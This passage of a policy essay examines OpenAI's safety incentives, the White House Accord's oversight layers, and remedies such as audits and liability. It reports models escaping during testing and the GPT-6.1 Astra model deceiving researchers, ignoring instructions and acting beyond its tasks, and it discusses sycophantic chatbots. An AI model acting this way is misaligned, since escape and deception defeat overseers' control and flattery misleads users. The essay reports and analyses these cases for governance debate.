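Product goals and security decisions also don't always come from the same people. Turley ran ChatGPT and set its goals for daily users, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions. Employees described this arrangement to the New York Times, according to a Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff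 also raised security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The company didn't yet track daily use closely, so retention targets can't explain all of its security problems.

The events of 2026 weaken the argument from separate tests, though, because the models escaped during testing. OpenAI had a process for dangerous capabilities, but its employees thought the company wasn't watching that process closely enough. In both 2025 and 2026, staff raised doubts that were hard to quantify. Managers went ahead because of users' approval in 2025 and a deadline in 2026, both of which were easier to measure.

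These cases therefore support a limited version of Adler's inference. The sycophancy case is some evidence of how OpenAI treats warnings that conflict with its targets, and the later security case strengthens it. Neither case shows that OpenAI would release a model it believed could cause a catastrophe. The staff were also right in both cases, and we don't know how often they raised false alarms or persuaded managers to stop.

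### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

One way to check is to look at what OpenAI did after it promised in May 2025 to let behavior problems, including deception and personality, block a launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). People had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement in capability, at least for a while.

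This decision is good evidence that a behavior problem can stop a launch at OpenAI. But the company announced it a week after pausing training and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing a deceptive model that week would have been very reckless, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a flawed model without outside scrutiny.

We also learn little from it about sycophancy. The closest case is probably adult mode, which OpenAI shelved partly to study emotional attachment, but that was a feature, not a new model. Companies rarely announce the versions they reject, so OpenAI may have turned down several sycophantic models, or none. The promise has held at least once for deception, but we can't tell from the public record whether it has held for sycophancy.

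### What the White House Accord covers

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
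- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord specifically mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. An auditor might interpret "alignment" broadly enough to include sycophancy, but the accord doesn't call for examining retention targets or how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. A companion chatbot could slowly isolate its users from their friends without failing any of the checks named in the accord.

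Trump's AI "constitution" is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord doesn't reduce what a lab loses by slowing down either, because it sets no common pace. In Gan's model, audits can lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety, but each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, the risk of catastrophe from racing would fall only from 75% to about 54%, while a common pace would lower it to about 4%. Those figures assume the race is very dangerous to begin with. Still, a company can pass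 an honest audit of its controls without changing its schedule or its retention targets.

### Remedies for each problem

Other remedies also tend to address one price of safety and leave the other alone:

| Remedy | Helps with pressure for speed? | Helps with pressure for use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common limit on speed | Yes | No | All the leading labs have to join |
| Rules on product design | No | Yes | Companies can find new ways to hold attention |
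| Liability | Partly | Partly | Some harm is hard to prove or too large to pay for |
| Limits on advertising | No | Partly | Subscriptions still reward attachment |
| A duty of loyalty to users | No | Yes | Courts have to decide what users' interests are |
| Changes to company structure | Partly | Partly | Directors may lack information or resolve |
| Outside audits of release decisions | Partly | Yes | Auditors need access and agreed standards |

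A rule against chatbots pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye would work even if every company wanted to break it, and it would protect a considerate company from losing users to a manipulative one. But a lab could follow the rule and still rush its security tests. A limit on development speed might give OpenAI more time to measure sycophancy, but to remove it, OpenAI would still have to accept losing the users who liked it.

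Liability is unusual because it can apply to any kind of harm. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus blamed the Hugging Face attack on greed. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he called for new management and wanted the board held liable if it did nothing. He predicted that the ignored warning emails would become the main exhibit in any lawsuit and compared them to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerous fuel tank. His view seems right for an attack with an identifiable victim and a written warning, which slower kinds of harm usually lack.

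Limits on advertising would target one reason companies have to keep free users talking. They would do little to slow research at OpenAI, since ads bring in a small share of its revenue, and they would not stop a subscription app from making people feel guilty about canceling.

A duty of loyalty would go further and require a company to put users' interests first in some decisions, much as a lawyer must not prolong a case to earn more fees. Companion apps seem the best place to start, because they invite people to trust them as friends. But a court would have to distinguish a companion that exploits someone's loneliness from one that relieves it, and researchers don't yet have a clear test.

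Changing who controls a company could affect its incentive to make AI safe. In 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, a key part of the agreements that let the company restructure, according to Fortune (2025). Such a committee could help with flattery as well as weapons if it saw testers' doubts alongside usage figures. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may think public shareholders would make those decisions harder. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who also want returns.

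Outside audits of release decisions look most useful for preventing the kind of failure that produced HH. An auditor could ask which measures counted in favor of a launch, who objected, and who overruled them, without having to know how warm a chatbot should be. An audit in April 2025 would have revealed that OpenAI had no sycophancy test for releases and that its testers had doubts. A company that had to explain its decisions to an outsider would also find it harder to dismiss a warning just because it came without a number.

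Audits depend on other work being done first, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that relies on severe-risk tests, comparable reports and third-party audits. It concludes that these duties have to be carried out in sequence, with prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. An audit of engagement would have the same problem. If companies define sycophancy differently, an auditor can check whether each follows its own rules but can't easily compare them. Once companies have a common score, they may start training for it.

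### Where the critics still disagree

People who worry about corporate power and people who worry about catastrophe mostly agree that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products, but they disagree about why the products go wrong and what to do first.

Bruce Schneier treats flattery as a choice developers make. Adler is less sure that they know how to avoid it. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, which Adler wrote after the GPT-4o rollback, wonders whether preventing misbehavior might be "way harder than today's world can manage". Some evidence supports each view. Some of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested hardly ever gave in to users, while Claude still flattered some people despite Anthropic's instructions not to.

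Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, combines the two explanations. 杨 quotes him as blaming the company for both poor security and careless training that made its models prone to dangerous acts, and as saying that its rivals aren't much better. If he is right, better incentives would help, but even a company with excellent incentives would still have to learn to train its models more reliably.

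Schneier and many AI safety writers disagree more sharply about slowing down. Those writers want more time before the next capability arrives, while Schneier rejects pauses and wants to steer AI toward public benefit through taxes, antitrust enforcement and a legal duty for companies to consider more than their majority shareholders. He points to Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions that don't need to profit from it and have no obvious reason to keep people talking. That makes it a useful example for the argument about engagement. But a public model doesn't stop private companies from racing, and Schneier doesn't think slowing them should be the goal.

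A forum comment in *Adam Newgas's Shortform* raises the possibility that the commercial race could replace the dangerous one, but describes it as unlikely. Companies would compete for market dominance and stop trying to make models more intelligent, which might please people who want a pause. The same discussion gives a good reason to doubt this. A more intelligent model can also understand its users better and flatter them more skillfully, so a company that wanted only to keep its users would still have a reason to build more capable AI.
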